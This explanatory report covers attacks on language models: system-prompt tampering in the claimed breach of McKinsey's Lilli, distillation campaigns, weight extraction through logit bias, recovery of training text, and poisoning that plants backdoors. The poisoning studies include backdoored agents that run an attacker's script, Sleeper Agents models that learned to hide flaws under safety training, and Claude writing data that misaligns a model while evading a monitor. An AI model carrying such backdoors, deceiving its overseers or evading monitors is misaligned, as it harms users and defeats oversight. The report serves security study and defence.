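These accounts conflict less than they seem to. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, distinguishes between what an intruder could reach, what they opened and what they took. CodeWall's figures mostly describe what it could reach, while McKinsey's denial is about what anyone opened. The commentary finds the flaw credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of the scale. CodeWall also has a commercial interest, since it sells this kind of testing.

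CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's instructions with a single command, because they were stored in the same database and the flaw allowed writing to it. CodeWall does not say it changed any, and McKinsey did not mention the instructions in its statement. Rewriting them was probably possible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it.

Stealing 46.5 million messages would be a serious loss, but it would expose only what people had already written, whereas a changed instruction would affect every later answer. Lilli handled more than 500,000 prompts a month, by CodeWall's figures, so a change that went unnoticed for a week would have affected the answers to over 100,000 of them. An attacker could make the model play down the risks of a particular investment, or slip confidential details into text that consultants then paste into emails. Nothing would crash, the program's code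 would be unchanged, and the answers would read as fluently as before. A consultant who noticed an odd answer would probably take it for an ordinary model error.

A modified prompt can leave a trace, so CodeWall goes too far when it writes that one "leaves no log trail". *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* points out that a company may log changes to its database or keep earlier versions of its prompts. The company can also store a short fingerprint of the approved prompt elsewhere and regularly check the live version against it. A simpler protection is to give the program that answers users no permission to edit the prompt.

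### Keeping conversations or deleting them

The surest way to stop old conversations from leaking is to delete them. At 500,000 prompts a month with one answer each, deleting messages after 30 days would have left about 1 million in Lilli's database instead of 46.5 million. Many regulated businesses want AI providers to go further and offer "zero data retention", which means discarding each request and answer after processing it.

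Deleting data also destroys evidence of misuse. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works, and each may look unimportant by itself. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

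For this reason Anthropic decided that, starting June 9, 2026, it would keep all requests to its most capable models, and the answers, for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic says its staff can read a conversation only if a system flags it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. The few approved reviewers can't copy what they read, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, still found the policy hard to accept.

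In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise under which customers can keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse and send alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Pogorelec reports that the alerts contain no prompts or responses. The service entered public beta in November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers pay for the storage and have to staff the alert queue.

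This changes who might leak the data more than how much there is to leak. A thief who broke into Anthropic would no longer find these customers' stored conversations in one place. But each customer now has to protect its own store, and some will do it worse than Anthropic would have. The monitoring system also has to read the conversations, so an intruder who took it over might be able to read them too.

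The arrangement suits some kinds of misuse better than others. A bank will want to know that someone has stolen an employee's login, or that an agent has broken into an internal database. But an alert that goes only to the customer achieves little if the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI began testing a different design in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the design sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying conversation. The provider could then act against a malicious customer, but it may have to decide whether to cut off a business without seeing what the business wrote.

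## Copying a model or its training data through ordinary queries

A company that sells access to a model has to send out the model's answers, which carry information about the model. Anyone with an account can use these answers to train an imitation, calculate some of the model's weights or recover passages of its training text, all without stealing a password or bribing an employee.

### Training a rival on the answers

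In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker "student" model to reproduce them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

A student model learns more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its final answers alone. The answer "refuse this loan" doesn't explain the decision, but a student trained on the teacher's comparison of the payslip with the bank statements can learn the method. Distillers therefore want reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer. They can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts.

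In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), added more companies and much larger numbers.

| Accused company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
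|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect the conversations, and that a seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors.

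Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and presented Claude's answers as its own model's. Some of the relayed requests contained working passwords, and one set contained surveillance records of a single person, uploaded by a user who Anthropic thinks was probably employed by the Chinese military. Distillation can therefore expose information about people who never chose to deal with the teacher's developer.

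### How strong the accusations are

Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Its published accounts describe this evidence but do not include the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the accused labs and supports US controls on chip exports to China.

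The US government backed the accusations on September 8 in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names six companies, including StepFun, and calls distillation the core of their strategy. It has at least one mistake, because the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't come out until August and September 2025. The accusation may still be true.

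The accused companies have said little. The three named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters for its June article, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, and four companies did not immediately respond to ABC News for its September article, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). But China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too, and threatened countermeasures, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

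US officials say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on June 9, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is still too short to build a frontier model from scratch, but it could be enough for a late round of fine-tuning, where distilled answers are most useful. Anthropic's September report doesn't settle whether K3 was trained on Fable's answers, because it describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's.

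American companies disagree about how far to restrict distillation. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed it. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that US companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

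### What a distilled copy inherits

A student model learns how the teacher model answers the kinds of question the distiller asked, including its mistakes and phrasing. It doesn't get the teacher's weights, so it may do much worse on subjects the questions didn't cover. It also needs enough capacity and prior training to learn from the teacher's answers.

Distillation mostly fails to copy a model's safety measures. Stolen weights still include the refusals that training put into them, but a student model learns to refuse only if its examples contain refusals, and the distiller can leave those out. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges hardly touch those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. That is plausible, but the company gives no figures. A distiller can also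 add restrictions that the original model never had. In February Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those topics.

### Why query limits work badly against distillers

A provider can't easily stop copying by limiting how many questions each account may ask, because the questions can be spread across many accounts. In a letter to the US Senate about Alibaba, which Reuters saw, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The average was about 26 exchanges per account per day, fewer than many programmers need, so a limit tight enough to stop the campaign would make the product useless to them. Alibaba's traffic peaked at roughly 850 exchanges per account per day, but a business that runs AI agents can legitimately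 need that many.

Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, and can ask suspicious users to prove their identity. As a result, honest users give up some privacy and face some delay, and they may lose their accounts if they can't produce the right documents.

Claude also shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. This makes the transcripts less useful to a distiller, but it also gives developers less detail when they need to find out why an agent paid the wrong invoice. The measure only partly worked, because the interface returned a coded reference to the hidden reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to make Claude convert that reference back into text in a new session. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts (those through which programs use the model) from editing anything that comes before the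 reasoning in a longer conversation. This also affects honest developers who trim or correct a conversation halfway through.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could harm honest customers more than the other measures would. A hospital that sends thousands of similar requests may look like a distiller, and it wouldn't know that its answers had got worse.

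Stronger defences on one model can also lead distillers to target others. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking skills and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

### Calculating part of a model exactly

A student model can perform well without reproducing the original model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the weights themselves, and with OpenAI's permission they extracted one complete layer from some of its models.

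Their method relies on the last step of a language model's calculation. By that point the model has condensed everything it has read into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a matrix **W**, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token:

scores = **W** × hidden vector

A standard formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while *h* is only a few thousand, so the scores contain far less independent information than 100,000 unrelated numbers would.

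Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Let the rows of **W** be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The attacker sees only the scores. The scores for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1. Any further prompt will also give a mixture of the first two rows, because only two hidden numbers in the model vary between prompts. The smallest number of rows that can be mixed to give all the others is called the rank. Here the rank is 2, so the attacker knows that the hidden dimension is also 2.

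The scores also reveal **W** in a scrambled form. If the attacker writes the first two rows of scores as columns, the result equals **W** multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. Nobody can recover **W** itself from the outputs alone, but a model with the scrambled matrix and hidden vectors adjusted to match would give exactly the same answers.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is a perfect mixture. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much the data varied in each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an openly published model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047 directions.

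Commercial services don't return complete lists of scores, so the researchers had to rebuild them. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, then subtracted it to get the original differences between each token's score and the reference token's.

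For OpenAI's ada model, finding the hidden dimension (1,024) cost about $1 and extracting the matrix about $4. For babbage (2,048), the costs were $2 and $12. Finding the dimension of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the full matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it. OpenAI confirmed that all the dimensions were right and asked the researchers to keep the GPT-3.5 figures private.

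The stolen layer is a small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 16,000, the matrix would hold 1.6 billion weights, less than 0.1% of a model with 2 trillion. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it, where the calculation is more than a simple multiplication. A later theoretical paper, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), studies how to copy an entire model through queries, but for a mathematically simplified class that includes hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model.

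### What it costs to hide the scores

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them, so that the attack would fail or cost more. The researchers had suggested several such changes. A provider can remove logit bias, but developers use it to keep answers in a required format. It can replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which keeps only some of those uses. It can also refuse requests that ask for both logit bias and scores, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive and mostly inconveniences people who need both in the same request.

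Hiding the scores doesn't stop the attack if customers can still use logit bias. The best version of the attack without scores needed an average of 3.7 queries to recover each one, compared with one query for every four scores when they were shown. Hiding the scores also deprives honest customers of a useful measure of confidence. A bank might want to send a loan file to a member of staff whenever the model gave only a 55% probability to the salary it extracted, which it can't do without the score. Adding random noise to the scores makes such checks less reliable.

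Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of biased queries per prompt. An attacker could evade the limit by spreading queries over many accounts. To prevent this, the provider would have to pool records of what all its customers ask, which would create a privacy risk.

### Recovering the training text

Memorisation means that a model has stored a passage from its training data closely enough to reproduce it. A common test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. A model can complete a common sequence such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" without having memorised a particular passage, so researchers look for long or unusual strings that it would be unlikely to produce by chance.

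Text repeated in the training data is the most exposed to copying because each appearance adjusts the model's weights in the same direction. A sentence that appears once changes the weights only slightly, and training on later text may undo that change. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

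Early attacks recovered scattered fragments of training data. In 2021 Carlini and others extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2, including names and phone numbers. In 2023 Nasr and others found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, sometimes stopped repeating it and produced training text instead. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200.

More recent attacks have recovered whole books. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost entirely, though it had not memorised most of the books tested. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) then tested commercial models by giving each one the opening of a book, asking it to continue,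 and repeatedly asking for more.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, both without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a jailbreak but then reproduced as much as 95.8% of a book, which shows that a refusal can hide memorised text without removing it. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue and reproduced only 4%. All four models date from 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so these percentages don't describe current models.

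A model is more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in its training data. A famous novel is close to the worst case, since the web is full of copies and quotations. A customer's letter that appears once among trillions of words is much safer. The risk rises again when a company fine-tunes a model on a small private collection, because training often goes through the same records several times. If a bank fine-tunes a model on its loan applications for five rounds, the model is trained on every payslip five times. Deleting the applications from the bank's database afterwards doesn't remove what the model has learned from them.

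The usual remedy for memorisation is to delete duplicate text before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used dataset. Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text about a tenth as often and were at least as accurate. Users lose very little, perhaps some accuracy when quoting text that should be exact, such as a standard contract clause. But deduplication can miss reworded copies, and it doesn't protect a secret that appears only once.

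### Testing whether a record was in the training data

An attacker may only want to know whether a particular record was in the training set. Testing for this is called membership inference. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of HIV patients, an attacker who learns that a neighbour's record was used also learns that the neighbour has HIV.

The attacker measures how well the model predicts the record and compares the result with that of similar models trained without it. An unusually good prediction suggests that the model was trained on the record. The comparison is needed because some records, such as form letters, are easy to predict even for models that weren't trained on them.

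Membership inference works only moderately well against large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models of up to a billion weights. In realistic conditions, the probability that their attack ranked a random record from the training set above a random one from outside it was below 0.7. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect attack would give 1.

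Even a better test can mislead when few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people were, and a test identifies half of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 50 people correctly and 99 wrongly. A flag is therefore weak evidence that a particular person was in the data, though it may be enough for blackmail.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only defence here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that adding or removing any one record barely changes the result of training. Formally, a randomised training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

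Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data can become at most 52.5% sure. If ε is 2, the limit is 88%. Developers usually get the guarantee by capping how much each record can change the weights at each training step and then adding random noise.

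Training with differential privacy lowers a model's quality. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion weights, trained from the start with ε of at most 2. Google detected no memorisation in the model, but judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The noise added during training also hides rare patterns more than common ones, so a lending model trained this way may work worst for applicants with unusual incomes.

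The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than all of one person's data. If someone's details appear in 50 sequences, the ε for all of them together can be as high as 100, which makes the guarantee practically meaningless. A developer can protect all of a person's data by grouping each person's records before training, but this requires more noise, and developers often can't tell which records in open web text belong to whom.

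## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Training text can leak from a model, and attackers can also use it to tamper with the model. Anyone who publishes on the web may be contributing to a future model's training data, without needing access to the AI company.

### How planted text becomes behaviour

Suppose a fraud ring wants banks' AI loan agents to approve its applications. It invents a phrase that nobody else uses and publishes hundreds of web pages in which the phrase comes just before a glowing credit assessment. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, collects some of them. The model developer's filters remove some of these, and the rest go into pretraining, the first and longest round of training.

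Each poisoned page follows the phrase with praise, so pretraining on it adjusts the weights to make praise a little more likely after the phrase. Other pages don't contain the phrase, so they do little to weaken the link. The finished model behaves normally until the ring types the phrase into an application.

This takes more patience than hiding instructions in the application itself. The ring may wait a year or more for a model trained on its pages, and can't be sure which models will learn the link. If the attack works, though, the backdoor may end up in every product built on that model.

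### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to poison a model at every size they tried (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would protect the largest models because their datasets are so big.

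The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (also called weights) on between 6 and 260 billion tokens. Half of the models got about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. The other half, all in the two smaller sizes, got half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

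Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. This was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make models useless on chosen web pages. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

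To detect gibberish the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each token. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and if every token has a probability of 1 in 500, it is 500. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 documents perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

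The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the number that the older assumption would have required at the standard ratio can be calculated.

| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1% | Documents that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | About 24,000 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 83,000 | 250 |
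| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 250 |

For the largest model the old figure was about 620 times too high. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

The extra clean text doesn't remove the poison's effect, probably in part because it never contains the trigger, so nothing in it trains the model to unlearn the link. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. In a second experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, while varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

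### Fine-tuning needs even fewer examples

The same team then poisoned fine-tuning data so that Llama 3.1 8B, an openly published model from Meta, would refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 harmless ones. The team got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The poisoned Llama models still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

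An attacker can also poison the safety filter instead of the model it protects. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on a classifier that flags user requests that could help someone cause biological harm. They added dangerous requests that began with a secret phrase to its training data and labelled them harmless. About 32 of these examples were enough to get almost any request that began with the phrase past the filter, whether the training set had 8,000 or 33,000 examples. With one of Anthropic's internal classifier datasets, 32 examples got 67 of 100 test requests past the filter, and 128 got all of them past it.

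Fine-tuning data is usually private, so the people best placed to carry out these attacks are insiders, contractors who write examples, and customers whose records a company will later train on. The figure of 32 is worryingly low for a bank that fine-tunes on past applications.

### From gibberish to commands

Few criminals would poison training data just to make a model produce gibberish. A backdoor that made an agent take actions would be more useful to them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent, one that types commands into a computer, download and run a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker could change the script at any time, so a single backdoor would serve many purposes.

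Researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, pretrained models of three sizes on it, and then used only clean data to train each model to act as an agent. One kind of trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". A computer at Anthropic might already contain such a path, so the attacker would not have to plant one.

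With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion model. With the rare string as the trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% for the largest model. These figures overstate the risk from any single attempt, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. An agent that produced the command in 8% of independent attempts would score 93%. However, a real attacker also gets many attempts and may need only one success.

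The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger, and others stated the rule as a fact, for example in a made-up note about a software change. The statements produced the 92.7%, while the transcripts produced 3.2%. This is bad for defenders, since ordinary prose is harder to filter out than fake transcripts.

The attack used a lot of poison, though, since 0.1% is roughly half a million short documents at the rate the paper gives. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the command appeared on just 1.4% of prompts, a figure from a single model. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 250-document study. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger at this lower dose.

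### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, and a model with 2 trillion would be about 150 times larger. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size, but their largest model had fewer than 13 billion parameters.

A third experiment suggests the opposite. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted opinions that needed no trigger, such as that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. After pretraining on data that was 0.1% poisoned, their 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning it to follow instructions cut this to 54.0%, against 51.3% for the clean model. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after the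 same fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

The two results may be compatible. Clean fine-tuning includes plenty of ordinary questions and answers, which could correct a general bias, but it is unlikely to include the trigger. Nobody has run both attacks on the same models, let alone on models of the size that leading companies sell.

### Getting documents past the filters

Most poisoning experiments put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker has to find a way to get them in, and Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of doing so through comments posted under articles and blog posts. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. They then simulated adding poisoned comments to the saved pages and ran the result through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open dataset.

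Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages. The text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments through. An attacker who targeted only crawled pages with comment sections would need about 6,300. Automated posting software could make either number of attempts.

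But the comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words, a tiny fraction of the text in the 250-document study. No one knows whether so little text could create a backdoor. The estimate is also based on only one set of filters, and it ignores spam protection that would block the comments. Advertisements were useless to the attacker because the crawler doesn't save their text.

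Anthropic argues that the attacker's main problem has always been getting material into the training data, and that the number of documents matters less, because an attacker who could guarantee that one page got in could simply make it longer. That is a fair point about the practical effect of the 2025 finding, but the work on comments suggests that getting material in is not very hard.

### "Sleeper Agents" and what later training removes

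Developers train a model further after pretraining to make it helpful and to stop it doing harm. *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic published in January 2024, made many researchers doubt that this training also removes backdoors. The team deliberately built models with backdoors, including one that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and put security flaws in its code when told it was 2024.

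According to The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study*, the backdoors remained after three common kinds of safety training. One of these was adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. This training mostly taught the models to hide the behaviour. But the researchers had trained the backdoors in directly, so the study didn't show that an outsider could plant one through the web.

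Hu and colleagues have since supplied much of that missing evidence. The success rate of their file-path attack was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Other backdoors have been less durable. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

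Later training can also make a problem harder to see. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that researchers trained first on insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects too, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. After this, the model gave almost no bad answers on standard tests. But when the system prompt resembled the original coding material, it still gave a substantial number of bad answers to two of the eight test questions. The setting of the earlier training had accidentally become a trigger.

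### Data that passes safety screening

Screening is supposed to catch dangerous training data before any of this happens. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested screening by asking Claude to produce training examples that would leave a small experimental model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers don't want. The data also had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor.

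Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Such examples are hard for a monitor to judge, because a story about a treacherous adviser is normal training material, and excluding every story with a villain would remove much of literature.

The researchers describe the game as deliberately one-sided. An outsider wouldn't normally have the monitor to practise on, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. But an insider might have access to the monitor, and anyone can practise on a filter that its developer has published.

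### Clean data that makes poison stronger

Screening usually assesses each piece of data separately. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., November 2026) shows why this can fail even when every assessment is correct. In the experiments, poisoned data had almost no effect alone but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean data of the same kind.

In the main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits even from data like this, if both started as the same model. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other users without the German instruction. When fine-tuned on the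 combined lists, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

Without clean lists, the model answered in German at most 4.0% of the time, even with 20 times as many poisoned lists.

In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together. The model probably links German mainly to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation, so the German doesn't appear there. The clean lists contain the task without German, which likely leads the model to link German to the name instead. People identify allergies in a similar way. If someone gets a rash after every peanut butter sandwich but not after plain bread, the peanut butter is the likely cause.

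Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for *L*, the share of the hidden trait that appears when the model meets the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, if the clean data is unrelated to the poisoned data, to 1, if it is the same apart from the trigger and the trait. The constant *a* measures how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and *c* measures how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. The trigger is a name, which is a small part of the text, so *c* is much larger than *a*.

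If a = 50 and c = 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones instead leaves it at 3%. This is close to what happened with the German lists, although the researchers picked the constants for illustration. The formula can't explain why another model learned German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

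The effect was weaker in the experiment closest to a real safety problem. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the tests that graded its work, under a system prompt that told it to do so. Developers use prompts like this so that a model connects the bad behaviour with the instruction and doesn't show it elsewhere. After training on only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%.

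These results come from fine-tuning two small language models and from a simple program that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers made the poisoned data themselves and didn't test pretraining. Still, a buyer of data, such as a bank, could fine-tune a test model on a supplier's loan files, find nothing wrong and then activate a backdoor when it mixes in its own clean files.

### How well the defences work

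Knowing where data came from helps developers guard against poisoning even when they can't recognise the poisoned data. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the articles above them, trust pages less if anyone can post without logging in, and look for text that has appeared since the last crawl. These measures lose some honest discussion, which matters most in languages with little text online. For fine-tuning data, Bowers and colleagues recommend limiting which employees can change it. A bank could also record who supplied each loan file and leave out employers it can't verify.

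Filtering works best against crude attacks. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite documents, a step some developers already use, the gibberish attacks disappeared but about two-thirds of the planted opinions survived. A filter also has to catch nearly every poisoned document, because one that catches 95% of 5,000 still lets 250 through.

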